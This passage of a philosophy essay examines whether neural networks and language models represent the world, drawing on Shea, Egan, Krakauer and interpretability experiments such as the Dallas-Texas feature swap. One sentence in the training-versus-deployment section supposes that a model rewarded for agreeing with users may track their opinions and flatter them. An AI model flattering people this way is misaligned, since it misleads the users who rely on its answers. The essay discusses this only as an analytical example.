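Heemskerk accepts Egan's view that content belongs in a theory only if scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another and a natural relation fixes it. He tries to show that content can meet both conditions. His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture and hue of the skin). Each cell they recorded has its own list of 50 numbers, which describes how strongly it responds to each feature. The cell's response depends on the dot product of its list and the face's list. To calculate this, we multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add the results.

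With only one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 5). A cell with the list (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, so it responds only to shape. A cell with the list (0, 1) gives 5, so it responds only to appearance. Both compute a dot product, and Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao could tell the two kinds of cell apart only by what they encode. If the shape cells began to encode something else, either the monkey would get worse at recognising faces or its brain would have to recognise them in a new way.

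Egan could say that the cells compute different functions, since their lists differ. Heemskerk replies that the numbers in the lists are arbitrary unless we say which features of a face they stand for. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes correlations between cells and features of the world. His example shows that mathematics alone doesn't explain face recognition, but Egan never claimed that it does. He also concedes that any remark that these cells represent faces is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but never define "face".

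Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, questions a part of Egan's view that she treats as secure, the mathematical function that a system computes. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. Suppose the gate helps control a robot's arm and takes its inputs from touch sensors on the left and right of the gripping surface. If high voltage signals contact, OR explains how the arm moves. If low voltage signals contact, AND explains it. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If so, and if content is only a gloss, then part of the computation is also a gloss.

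Egan might reply that the wiring of the sensors determines which description is right, without appeal to content, and Shagrir mentions philosophers who hold roughly that view. But she would then be using causal relations to the world to choose between two descriptions of the same mechanism. Shea does the same when he chooses between "at L" and "near a black dot", and it is hard to see why the choice should be objective for the gate but a matter of convenience for the rat.

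### Representations nobody needs

Krakauer, who complained that Shea finds representations in systems that are too simple, thinks a system has representations only if it uses a model that it can run separately from what is happening to it at the moment, as a person does when planning a journey from an armchair. Where scientists can explain behaviour without such a model, he sees no reason to posit representations. For example, the dominant view in his own field is that people learn to correct their reaching movements by updating an inner model that predicts what a movement will do. But Krakauer and his colleagues have reported experiments suggesting that the brain adjusts its commands to the muscles directly, without using such a model.

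Shea accepts the experiments. On either account, the brain calculates with internal states to get the hand to its target, so on his theory both involve representations. He takes the same view of rats. Krakauer doubts that rats find their way by running through routes on an inner map, and Shea agrees that the evidence isn't conclusive. Rats may instead use a simpler "successor representation", roughly a record of which places tend to follow which. Shea thinks this would still be a representation.

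Shea argues that Krakauer has confused how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it true that it has them. Physicists need general relativity to explain a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, yet the structures that the theory describes exist on Earth too. Shea likewise accepts that a thermostat with separate sensors for sunlight and heat, which controls both a radiator and an air vent, may well have states with content, though we would learn almost nothing by saying so.

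The comparison with relativity has some force against Krakauer, because he agrees that planning with an inner model involves representations. It has none against Egan, who thinks that even the planning rat can be explained without content, and so would not accept that any case needs content as Mercury's orbit needs relativity. Krakauer can also reply that the cannonball obeys exactly the same equations as Mercury, whereas the thermostat has no model that it can run while the room stays as it is. He thinks such a model is what makes a state a representation.

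## What must be shown before an AI system is said to represent something?

Shea's theory does not restrict content to living things. Either design or learning can give a system a task function, so even Shea's thermostat with two sensors can have states with content, though we learn little by saying so. A computer-guided missile, by contrast, can use complicated internal processing to reach its target in many different circumstances. Shea thinks we may be unable, in practice, to explain such a system's behaviour without saying what its internal states represent.

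If a layer of an artificial neural network has 500 units, its activity at any moment is a list of 500 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. When engineers train a network to label photographs, the points for trains tend to gather in one region and the points for cherries in another. Shea argues that these clusters are vehicles, and that they represent properties of the samples that caused them to form. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, he adds that the representations are patterns across a whole layer, not the activity of single units, because the network performs its task by turning one such pattern into another.

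Shea's book came out in 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT, and he has since been cautious about language models. In his reply to Sarah Fisher in a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he considers a model that has learned from text alone which colours resemble which. He leaves open whether it has a representation of colours that it could use to run simulations, and says that research into the workings of trained networks is "in its infancy". Most claims about what his theory implies for language models therefore come from other people.

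### Why decoding is not enough

To find out what a brain represents, Shea suggests starting with behaviour that looks purposeful, working out which algorithms could produce it, and then looking inside the brain for the one it uses. For a trained network, we first ask which outcome the training or the designers stabilised, and whether the network produces it from varied inputs. We then have to find internal states that correlate with something in the world or mirror its structure, and show that the network uses that relation to perform its task.

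Researchers often look for correlations with a probe, a small program that they train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If a probe can predict this for sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity carries information about grammatical number. But the network might never use this information. Similarly, the neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activity and see how the network's behavior changes. If they erase the information about number and the network starts writing "the keys is", it was relying on that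 information.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that even if two networks encode the same inputs as similar, this doesn't settle what either network represents. They are responding to some researchers' proposal that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating a single reality. They also report that much of the similarity disappeared when other researchers allowed for the greater number of chance matches in larger models.

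Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of a network does with a state, and they credit Shea with an "emphasis on the downstream consumers" of representations. The advice is sound, but Shea's theory doesn't rely on consumers. In Millikan's theory, a consumer is whatever responds to a representation and thereby helps to fix what it means, as honeybees do when they watch a dance and fly to the nectar. Shea appeals instead to the task of the whole system. This makes his theory easier to apply to a neural network, where each layer feeds the next and it is hard to say which one is the consumer.

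### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that goes beyond decoding. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

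Single units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which are active for only one recognisable topic. They labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features for saying "Austin".

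They then tested this account by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

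Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a way to say exactly what such a result supports. Take a simple program that looks up the state a city is in and then looks up the capital of that state. The network implements the program if we can translate the network's states into the program's variables so that changes to one match changes to the other:

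τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the program, and i is a change to the network. On the left, we make the change, run the network and translate the result with τ. On the right, we make the corresponding change, ω(i), to the program and run that. Here, i replaces the Texas features with the California ones, ω(i) sets the program's "state" variable to California, and both sides give Sacramento. One match isn't enough, though, because the equation has to hold for a whole set of changes. Geiger and colleagues also warn that if we are too lax about which translations we allow, we may find too many representations.

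The result fits Shea's prediction that errors spread to later processing in ways that make sense given what was misrepresented. Sacramento is the wrong answer, but it would be right if Dallas were in California. The result also gives some reason to doubt Ramsey's claim that units in connectionist networks are mere receptors, because the Texas features, besides responding to mentions of Texas, combine with the features for "capital" to produce an answer that depends on both.

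The researchers caused this error, but Millière and Buckner describe a test for mistakes a model makes on its own. Suppose a model says that the capital of the state containing El Paso is Santa Fe, the capital of neighbouring New Mexico. If researchers find that the model's New Mexico features are active, and that it answers "Austin" when they replace those features with the Texas ones, they have evidence that the model misrepresented where El Paso is. Millière and Buckner point out that this test relies on a theory of content to determine what would make the model's internal state correct.

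Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside the two-step route, and they say that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. So they have good evidence that the model used an intermediate step in this case, but not that it usually answers such questions this way.

### Does the model represent Texas or only text?

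The swap shows that the model uses these features, but not that they are about Texas. They correlate with the state itself, but also with a pattern in what people write, since "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together. People also often write that Sacramento is the capital of California, so the model could have answered "Sacramento" using either correlation.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models have representations but does not decide whether these are about text or the world. For Yetman, a state is a representation if it carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman measures information as I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces our uncertainty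 about X. If a prompt is equally likely to concern Texas or California, our uncertainty is one bit. If we can tell for certain from the model's features which it is, no uncertainty remains, and the features carry one bit of information.

Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't require that representations explain success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. This is true, but it isn't a strong objection to Shea, because he ties content to the past successes that stabilised a behaviour, which allows any amount of failure now. And without some standard of success, it is hard to say whether a model that answers "Austin" has represented Texas correctly or has only produced the correct text.

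Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a story about an octopus to argue that a language model can represent only text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, retells the story. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, perhaps so well that neither notices. The octopus can send the signal for "coconut" at the right moments, but it seems to mean nothing by the signal. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that showing the octopus pictures wouldn't be enough, because linking a word to an image only links one representation to another. We would still need to know what makes the image about coconuts.

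Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to ask what could connect a language model's states to the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people will write. On Shea's theory, we have to look at the model's training to tell which task it has.

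Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so predicting a common falsehood counts as a success when the text contains it. Many developers then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, and may ask these people to prefer honest and helpful ones. Williams concludes that this second stage can give a model the task of giving true answers. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reach much the same conclusion. They argue that text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live in the world, and that further training keeps the internal states that help the model give true answers. People also rely on others' words for what they know about quarks and ancient cities.

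But the people who judge the answers may not have heard about Kraków either. If so, they will reward "Warsaw". Their approval shapes the model, and the truth matters only as far as they know it. The truth explains the model's success only if we add that the judges usually know it. By the reasoning Shea used to rule out black specks for the frog, the model's states would then seem to be about what the judges believe. Developers could weaken this objection by having the judges look up the answers. They could avoid it for some tasks, for example by running the code a model writes to see whether it works.

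Predicting text could also require a model to represent more than text. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a country's real capital and then alter it to produce a likely mistake. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello provides better evidence. Millière and Buckner report that other researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When those researchers changed the internal state for one square, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. The legal moves depend on the position, so training on moves favours states that track it. But later work suggests that the network relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure.

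Williams proposes a way to test whether a model's internal states represent geographical facts or patterns in text. The two can differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could shift the model's internal states to match the real capitals more closely, then shift them to match the common word pairs, and see which change helps the model more with the task it was trained on. The closest experiment Williams describes is by Chen and colleagues, who moved a model's internal states for cities towards or away from the cities' true coordinates. Moving them away made the model much worse at saying which country a city was in, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But Chen and colleagues didn't try the same with patterns in text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models were trained only to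 predict text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera or a robot body is not enough to settle the matter, because a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller has the same training history as before. They are more interested in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the position of the robot's body and its movements together. Some of the internal states of such a system may persist because they help it bring about a result in the world. This is the closest parallel to Shea's monkey, since whether a robot lifts a cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But if developers only train the system to copy recorded movements, they reward it for matching the recording, and the same doubt applies.

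### Training history or present use?

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes to replace training history with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming those plates, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

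On this proposal, a model trained only to predict text can have the task of answering factual questions as soon as someone uses it for that. Its states can then misrepresent the world by failing to make their usual contribution. The main argument for the proposal is that engineers study a model's internal states to predict and fix its failures in the job it does now, which may differ from what its training favoured.

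Shea already counts deliberate design as a source of functions, so the disagreement is mainly about whether use is enough. If it is, the same state could be about Texas in a copy of a model used for a quiz, and only about text in a copy used to imitate bad essays. Engineers might accept that, but they also need to explain behaviour that nobody wants. If training has rewarded a model for agreeing with its users, one of its states might track their opinions. The people who deploy the model want true answers, so this state doesn't contribute to the deployment function, but it explains why the model flatters people. We need the training history to explain why the state is there and what it is for.

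### From representations to agents

Even a system that represents goals may not be an agent. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea compares two ways of defining AI agents. On an instrumentalist view, a system has whatever goals make sense of its behaviour. This guarantees some coherence, because we can't make sense of behaviour that constantly undoes itself. A realist looks for goals among the system's internal states, and each of those goals could be real even if they conflict.

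An office assistant program might have one internal state that represents the goal of emptying the inbox and another that represents the goal of keeping every message in view. It could spend all day archiving messages and putting them back. Shea argues that realists should therefore count unity of purpose as part of what makes something an agent. A person at a buffet wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends, and has to balance the two fairly consistently to achieve either. Shea treats this coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too, and adds that a system needs more of it as its ways of pursuing its goals become more complex. Agency requires coherence but content doesn't, so the assistant's two states would still represent its goals. However, an engineer who found one of them couldn't predict from it what the program as a whole would do.

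### What would a deflationist make of the same experiments?

A deflationist could accept every result in the Texas experiment. This is an inference from Egan's account of brains, which treats vehicles as real and their content as a gloss. The features would be vehicles, and the swap would show how they affect one another and the model's answer. "Texas" would be a label that helps readers follow the process. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels, which they call "very rough interpretations", by reading examples.

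A deflationist could also say that there is no single answer to whether the features represent Texas or a pattern in text. Someone who wants to know how reliable the model is about geography will say Texas, while someone who studies how it predicts words will say a pattern in text. Swapping features can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the model to answer "Sacramento" after the swap.

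Williams's test would be more of a challenge. If matching the real capitals helped a model more than matching the common word pairs, a realist could say that the model's success depends on how the world is, whatever the theorist's interests. A deflationist would probably accept the result as a further fact about correlations and success, but deny that it makes one content the right one. Shea and Egan have the same disagreement over the frog, about whether the causal facts fix content. But researchers can inspect and alter almost anything inside a network, and its developers can keep a record of its training, so there should be much less doubt about the causal facts than there is with the frog.
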